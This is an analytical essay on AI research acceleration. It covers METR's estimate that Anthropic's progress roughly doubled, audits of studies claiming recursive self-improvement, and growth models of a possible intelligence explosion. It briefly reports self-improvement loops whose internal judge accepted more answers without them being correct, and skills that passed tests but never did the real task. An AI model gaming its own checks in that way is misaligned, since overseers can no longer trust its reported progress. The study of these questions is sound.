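In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next target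 is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures all measure the work that goes into a new model rather than how much faster the models improve, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, has now tried to measure that speed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough examination so far of a leading laboratory's research. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

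Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and internal documents on what AI had contributed on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring research speed met often with METR's staff and did some of the analysis with them. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

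The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access.

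According to Brinsa, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. An index of ability also has no natural unit. If a model first solves the easy half of a test and later the hard half, someone has to decide how much more the hard half is worth, and giving it more weight makes recent progress look faster. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

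The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the gap, which are that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would matter more here because, if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 looked slower than it was, part of the later acceleration did not happen.

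METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Some of the team disagreed. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before the assessment, according to thezvi, so they at least were not trying to confirm their own forecast.

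### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that more computing power, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration, because training computation had not started to grow faster. Computation still grew throughout, and presumably contributed to progress in both periods.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, then on the simplest reading it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

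The staff's own estimates of their productivity are far higher. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, their average estimate for a previous model was about half that. METR gave these polls very little weight because people put little effort into their answers, and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

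In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey of how staff used its models for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR cited its own earlier research, which found that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

The gap between 12 and 2 could arise because AI speeds up only some of a project's steps. If AI made a tenth of the steps 12 times as fast and didn't change the rest, the whole project would go only about 1.1 times as fast. If it did the same for half the steps, the project would go about 1.85 times as fast. A person who spends the day on the accelerated steps might still honestly report a twelvefold gain.

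METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, computation or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the other direction, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much difference a new model makes in practice.

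### The redactions, and Anthropic's reply

Readers outside Anthropic can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on them. It accepts that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. The published evidence centres on the benchmark index, and readers can't tell how much stronger or weaker the redacted evidence is.

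Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication and agreed with much of the report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that the effect was hard to quantify. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the following weeks.

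McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since a description of which methods speed up training would help any competitor, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. An independent reviewer that all sides trusted could solve part of the problem, but METR is already close to being one, and its readers still have to take its word.

### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to about two

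Anthropic had given lower figures weeks earlier. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

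Anthropic also publishes estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released.

Those extra models provide evidence on whether the faster pace has lasted. If an index rises 10 points per period, from 100 to 110 to 120, and then reads 139, the larger increase may have been a single jump. A next reading of 149 would mean the old pace had returned, while 158 would mean the pace had nearly doubled. thezvi writes that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models that followed make a lasting change more plausible.

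METR's assessment therefore replaces the September view that progress had not yet doubled in any sustained way. Later models and an outside reviewer support it. But the new estimate of "about two" has a wide margin of error, and a few models over one year can't show that the pace will hold. Progress that stayed at twice its earlier pace also wouldn't be an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising.

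The new figures also raise questions about Anthropic's safety policy, which contains an early-warning threshold for automated research. In a second paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

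### Faster research is not yet a new architecture

If AI accounts for most of the acceleration, it is helping to build its successors at Anthropic much more than it did a year earlier, though it still doesn't build them alone. Staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although they saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. McCandlish likewise takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

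The assessment also doesn't show that any AI system has designed a new architecture. The index records how well models do on tasks, so its score rises whether the cause is a new kind of network, better practice problems, cleaner data, a repaired bug or more experiments of the usual sort. Most of the progress in Li's dashcam project came from fixing software faults, and a laboratory could gain a good deal the same way with Claude doing the fixing.

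Anthropic's unreleased models may contain a design by Claude. Outsiders can't rule this out because the redactions cover what is driving the speed-up. But the tests of search space, recombination and scale all need a published design, and Anthropic has not yet published one that it credits to Claude. The best public evidence for AI-designed architectures still comes from small projects like ASI-ARCH.

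### When the question is open

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, but research also includes much work that is not well specified. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies of such work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

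The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similar result. This fits the laboratories' own account, in which AI does the coding and people decide what is worth doing and whether it has worked.

Two cases are a small sample, and the judges had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions, which may have made them harder to please. Both models are also weaker than those Anthropic's staff were using by October. But the experiment tests whether experts accept an agent's conclusions, which counts of merged code don't measure, because an agent can write a lot of correct code and still fail to convince them.

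### What studies of self-improvement actually measure

Many smaller projects claim that their systems do more than assist. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies of self-improving systems in full, from a set of papers fixed in October 2026. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursive self-improvement. For each one, Chen and colleagues recorded what the researchers claimed and whether their experiments could support it.

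They separate claims about the finished system from claims about the process that made it. The difference matters because each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | How many studies had it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tests on tasks that played no part in choosing it | 60% of the 90 |
| The loop works reliably | At least two complete reruns, each tested | 22% of the 90 |
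| The improver itself got better | Old and new improver applied to the same starting system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that made the claim |

Of those 26 studies, 23 reported a relevant comparison, which usually favoured the new process. But most of these comparisons changed both the improver and the agent it started from. For example, an old improver might raise an agent's score from 40 to 60, and a new one might then raise it from 60 to 70. The new improver made the smaller gain, but it started with a stronger agent, which is harder to improve. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to start both with the agent that scores 60. If the old improver raises its score to 68 and the new one raises it to 70, the new one is slightly better, but most of the later progress would have happened without it.

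Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Zhang and colleagues came close to running one in their hyperagent experiment, when they gave frozen meta agents 50 attempts each at the same new job. Comparing a loop that can change its improver with one that can't gives weaker evidence, because it measures the whole run rather than the later improver alone. To show that gains compound, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which the new improver's advantage grows from one test to the next.

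Trying more variants is enough to raise the best score. Researchers therefore need to test the original improver with the same amount of computation as its successor, which is as important as giving both the same starting point.

Loops can go wrong without their own scores showing it. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's built-in judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for. New tasks alone won't expose such errors if the final evaluation uses a judge with the same weaknesses as the one inside the loop.

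The audit has limits. A claim can be true even if the evidence for it is missing, and the audit did find four sound comparisons. Its results also depend on readers' judgments about which experiments count. In a random sample that a person coded independently, only 45% of the recursive studies tested their final system on unused tasks, and 14% tested reruns. Both figures are lower than in the full set, but the pattern is the same, as it is in a set of 20 well-known earlier works.

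The same distinctions apply to METR's assessment, which isn't part of the audit. Anthropic's successive models did better on the index, so the products improved, and faster than before. But the staff, the data and the computing budget changed along with Claude, and nobody can rerun that history to separate their effects.

A swap test in a laboratory would compare two similar teams with the same starting model and computing budget. One would work with the Claude of February and the other with the Claude of October, to see which team trained the better model in three months. A company in a race has little reason to keep half of its researchers on the older Claude for that long, but it could run the experiment with small models. If the October team won clearly, that would be direct evidence that a newer Claude is more useful for building AI, although the people on both teams would still be doing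 part of the designing.

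## Whether the gains compound

Even if the October team clearly won such a test, AI progress would not necessarily keep speeding up. The newer Claude might contribute 20% more research effort than the older one, while the next improvement required 50% more effort than the last. If that pattern continued, each successor would be a better designer than its maker but take 25% longer to produce. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the key issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

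### A model with one unknown

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and progress speeds up.

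Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

The general form uses S for the level of the software and E for all the research effort accumulated so far:

S = E^r

The exponent r is the number of times the software doubles when accumulated effort doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so effort arrives in proportion to S. Doubling S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But effort also arrives twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first takes 30 days, the rest go like this:

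| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 121 days | 188 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 105 days | 144 days |

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 275 days. No real process does that, so the model must fail before then. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin. If r is 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the software still improves 32-fold in ten months.

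Self-play lacks the second half of this loop. AlphaGo Zero's better weights produced better games, but its learning rule stayed the same, and a stronger network of the same size evaluates positions no faster. In the model, effort therefore arrives at a constant rate, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 1.78 times as long when r is 1.2. The doublings don't get shorter at any value of r. A system that redesigns itself could avoid this slowdown, but only if its new designs speed up the research.

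### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while accumulated effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling of efficiency would take 1.19 times as long as the last if r were 0.8, and 0.67 times as long if r were 2.4.

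Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from experience, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson consider these estimates less relevant to leading AI systems, for which they conclude that r is probably above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also put a lot of probability on values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But their ranges include values below 1, and they stress that the data on research effort and results are imperfect. Historical data are unlikely to settle the matter, because researchers also had more computing power every year. If that extra computing power produced part of the progress, adding researchers without adding computing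 power would achieve less than these estimates imply.

### More researchers, the same chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. How well one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by planning experiments more carefully. When it is low, they mostly wait in a queue. A standard formula for research output R from labour L and computing power C, with equal weights, is

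R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose that AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 30-fold. As the elasticity approaches 1, the increase approaches 10-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no number of additional researchers would raise it further than that.

With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, doubling the labour raises research output only by a factor of √2, so r must exceed 2 for progress to speed up. At Epoch's median of 1.4, each doubling would then take 1.16 times as long as the last, instead of 0.82 times.

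Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They inferred it from how the laboratories responded to changes in relative prices. If laboratories use 25% more computing per researcher when computing gets 10% cheaper relative to researchers, the elasticity is about 2.5. If they hardly change the mix, it is close to zero.

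Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. When they counted all the computing used for research, they found that chips and researchers looked like good substitutes. When they adjusted for the growing size of frontier models, the two looked like complements, which means each is of little use without the other. The adjustment matters because a laboratory with ten times the computing power can run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before if a frontier model also takes ten times as much computing power to train.

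The dispute is partly about how large an experiment has to be. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The computing used for experiments was enough to repeat the year's final runs only about nine times. If discoveries need tests of that size, a million AI researchers with the same computing could run only about nine in total.

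Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Doubling efficiency does allow twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. But the advantage disappears if researchers use the freed compute to build larger models that need larger tests, or if the best ideas, like the transformer, show their full value only at large scale.

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that automation speeds up growth, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks that improve least limit total output. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that automating new tasks fast enough can offset these bottlenecks.

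### Nine per cent against fifteen

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, with seven other economists, put the pieces together in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They trace several feedback channels:

- Existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find new ones.
- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- Capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data.
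- More efficient software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips.

For the software loop alone, they derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They use 1 for r because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the last term, and each point on it corresponds to about 15% more efficiency. The condition is therefore met if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%.

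Nobody has measured that directly, so the economists make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. The economists think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but even 9% is below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

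That verdict depends heavily on r. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% gain. But if Claude had really made staff only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% a point, below the threshold for either value of r.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI rapidly became more useful, so the current rate could pass the threshold some time before the average does. For example, if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point.

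In a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's *Notes* listed no revised calculation as of 16 November 2026, so the 9% predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The calculation leaves out the money loop, which would make acceleration easier to reach but works more slowly. Acceleration could also be brief if AI improves only some parts of training, because the other parts would soon account for most of the cost. The economists expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, which are expensive to check. Research could therefore speed up considerably while architecture design remained slow.

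### Delays and lost gains

In the simple growth model, every improvement helps the next piece of research immediately. In practice, somebody has to test it, build it into a new model, train the model and give researchers access. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay, along with the gains that get lost on the way. The central quantity is a reproduction number:

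reproduction number = (share of the gain that survives × potential gain in research productivity) / (increase in difficulty)

Whether the gains compound depends on the ratio of the productivity gain that reaches a working successor to the added difficulty of the next step. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect fades. Suppose one step makes research 30% more productive but makes the next step 20% harder. If half the gain reaches a working successor, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75. If 80% does, it is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.2. The same AI system's gains could therefore grow or fade, depending on how well the laboratory uses its work.

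Gains are lost when results fail evaluation, when code is unsafe to run, or when an improvement never makes it into the next model. Human involvement doesn't by itself cause these losses. A laboratory where people efficiently check and adopt AI-written changes may lose less than one whose autonomous agents produce unreliable results.

Even when the number is above 1, the length of each cycle limits how fast gains compound. At 1.2, an extra gain grows by at most a fifth per cycle, so it takes at least 3.8 cycles to double. With a new model every six months, doubling takes nearly two years, however many researchers the laboratory has. With a new model every month, it would take less than four months.

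In Burtsev's basic model, spending more or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled doesn't show that its gains compound. The reproduction number can also fall as researchers use up the possibilities of one approach, although a new architecture could open up more. Laboratories also learn from one another, so improvements could compound across the industry even if they don't within any one company. For example, if each of two laboratories had a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and each improvement also led to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other laboratory, the combined number would be 1.1.

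Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, emphasises the losses in his essay *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to prevent a rapid takeoff, partly because adding more agents brings diminishing returns. This is a strong objection to forecasts that assume each additional agent contributes as much as the last. But losses rule out compounding only if they keep the reproduction number below 1, and laboratories have strong reasons to reduce them.

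### Harder ideas and theoretical limits

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued more broadly in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Most human ability, he wrote, comes from civilisation's tools and accumulated knowledge, so a brain alone, however good, could not set off an intelligence explosion. He also argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better tools, yet exponentially growing effort has produced only roughly linear progress. His explanation was that when one part of a system improves, other parts become the bottleneck.

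An AI system would not have to start alone, though, since it would have the same libraries, software and laboratories as its makers, and many copies could work together, much as Hall imagined. The comparison with science is harder to answer, but science is closer to what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement, so we can't infer from it how a process would behave if its researchers improved too.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised related doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that good ideas get harder to find and that huge increases in computing power have often led to only steady gains in performance. Steady gains are hard to interpret because whether they look steady depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear progress in points is exponential progress in odds.

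Much of the evidence on ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so r was about 5 by this measure. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.3. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the growth model's result depends on how quickly they do. The estimates from chips and from the whole economy differ too widely to settle that rate for AI.

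Yampolskiy's limits come from physics and the theory of computation. Finite matter and energy can do only a finite amount of computing. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program's behaviour has some interesting property, such as being more intelligent than its predecessor. A deterministic program that rewrites itself without outside input also adds almost no new information, in the sense that anyone could reproduce its millionth version from the first version and the number one million, which takes only about 20 bits to write down.

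These limits don't clearly stop a system from getting much better at AI research. Physical limits allow human-level intelligence, since brains achieve it. A system that accepts some mistakes can test its successors on a sample of tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The information limit restricts skill little, because computation can make usable the knowledge that is already implicit in a short program. The rules of Go and AlphaGo Zero's training program take up far less space than its finished weights, yet running that program for three days turned random play into superhuman play.

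### The case for sheer numbers

The opposing argument is that AI researchers would be so numerous, cheap and fast that friction wouldn't matter much. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems that run around the clock. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. They suggest that software efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

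This argument doesn't require r to be above 1. In the growth model, 100 times as many researchers cut the time for each doubling by a factor of 100. With r at 0.7, ten doublings would take 16 days instead of 4.4 years, which would look much like an explosion even though progress would be slowing throughout.

The weak point is the assumption that 100 times as many researchers do 100 times as much research. If chips and researchers are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, that many researchers would less than double research output, and the ten doublings would still take over two years. Eth and Davidson note that early AI researchers may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would equal only a few thousand people.

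*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, at increasing levels of spending. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. This suggests that, for the agents tested, more spending was a poor substitute for better ideas, though the agents' result comes from one run and better models may level off later.

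In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software alone then delivers more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it delivers more than ten years' worth. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. The survey's odds are lower partly because they include the possibility that full automation doesn't arrive by 2029.

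## Whether general intelligence needs a new design

Software could improve very fast without becoming more general. Suppose a program designs Go-playing systems, and each new one needs half as much training as the last. The program may be getting better at design, but everything it makes still plays only Go. A system could also become more general without getting better at designing other systems.

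Scientific American suggests that a system with reasoning flexible enough to carry over from one field to another, and with access to its own code and training, might soon pass human ability. In that account, generality comes first and leads to better design. For AI systems to reach general intelligence by designing their successors, the design process would instead have to favour designs that lead to more general systems, and whether it can depends on what "general" means.

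### Breadth of skill and efficiency of learning

Some definitions of general intelligence are based on what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It applies the kinds of tests psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%. Genewein and colleagues use a similar standard, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

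Behind their standard is a mathematical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors. It adds up an agent's results on every task that a computer could pose:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A 10-bit task therefore counts twice as much as an 11-bit one. Nobody can calculate this score, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general method for finding K. Practical tests use a short list of tasks instead, and their total score can hide a serious gap. If a test weights ten abilities equally, a system with full marks on nine and zero on long-term memory scores 90%, though a person with no long-term memory could hardly hold a job.

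The other family concerns how a system gets its skills. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. His example is a lookup table that pairs video game situations with good actions and, in a new situation, uses the action from the nearest entry. With enough entries, it could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would be no better at anything else. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

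Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For a single task, a much simplified version is:

efficiency = skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 990. Counting knowledge and practice together, the first needed 20 units and the second needed 1,000, so the first is 50 times as efficient, even though both would get the same score on a test of breadth.

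This definition separates the learner from what it learns. In Chollet's terms, AlphaGo Zero's training procedure is an "intelligent system" and the trained network it produces is a "skill program". Self-play produces a skill program, while a redesign can change the procedure itself. By this measure the procedure was not very intelligent, because it used 4.9 million games, which would take a person about 560 years of nonstop play at an hour a game.

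Chollet's basic measure of intelligence accounts for experience but not computation. By this measure, a new design would count as more intelligent if it reached the same strength in far fewer games, but not if it played the same games on half the chips. A compute-equivalent gain can therefore be large without making a system any more general in this sense.

Both kinds of definition can be misused. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's can be so narrow that a test measures skill at one kind of puzzle. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he doubts that even human intelligence is general in an absolute sense. He compares it to physical fitness, since a very fit person can run a marathon and climb a mountain but wouldn't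 survive long on the surface of Venus.

### More computation, more experience or a different architecture

Some researchers expect current designs to be enough for general intelligence, given more computation, data and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also included gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving a model tools and time to reason so that it can use abilities it already has.

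Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for about 45% of that growth. A forecast that extends this growth already assumes that designs will keep improving steadily, even if most of the improvements are small.

A theoretical argument also supports present designs. It is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but a large network that learns to predict enormous amounts of varied data may approximate its predictive part, and developers could then add planning. Genewein and colleagues find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to this approach, though they call the argument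 incomplete.

They also report fairly broad agreement that the current approach won't reach AGI without additions, such as much longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training, which they regard as evolutions of that approach. This makes the first position hard to refute, because its supporters can count almost any successful addition as part of the current approach.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI systems mainly lack experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over years from the consequences of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a person's opinion of its advice. To show what experience can add, they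 cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the same worry with a thought experiment about a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could have reasoned its way to general relativity, because it would have lacked calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. They call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier" and say that overcoming it might require systems to form concepts from raw observations and test them in the world.

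Silver and Sutton want, in effect, to apply AlphaGo Zero's training loop beyond Go. That may require a new design, because current models' weights are frozen during use, and a system that learns for years needs a rule for updating its weights without losing old skills. Silver's later work on DiscoRL, in which the experience of many agents shaped the learning rule itself, also suggests that a new design may be needed.

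Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a different architecture. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes separate modules for perception, memory, predicting the results of actions, rating those results and choosing actions. The predicting module, or world model, works with abstract descriptions and ignores unpredictable details. At a junction, for example, it should predict which way a car will turn, but not how the leaves behind the car will move. MuZero also plans with learned internal states, but it learns them mainly from rewards and search results, whereas LeCun wants most of the learning to come from observation.

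If LeCun is right, automated design might not find the missing architecture, because the language models that now do the designing would lack the abilities it is meant to supply. ASI-ARCH's reliance on published ideas gives some support to that concern.

A designer doesn't need the abilities of what it designs, so an AI system without general intelligence might still design a successor that has it. Random mutations in AutoML-Zero produced a neural network, and natural evolution produced the human brain. A designer with little understanding can make up for it with a huge number of trials, as long as something reliably picks out the better candidates.

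### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes automating nearly all the work of designing an intelligent machine. He contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the machine's parts one by one and someone eventually has to combine them. Even if only 30 parts mattered and each was either included or left out, there would be about a billion possible combinations.

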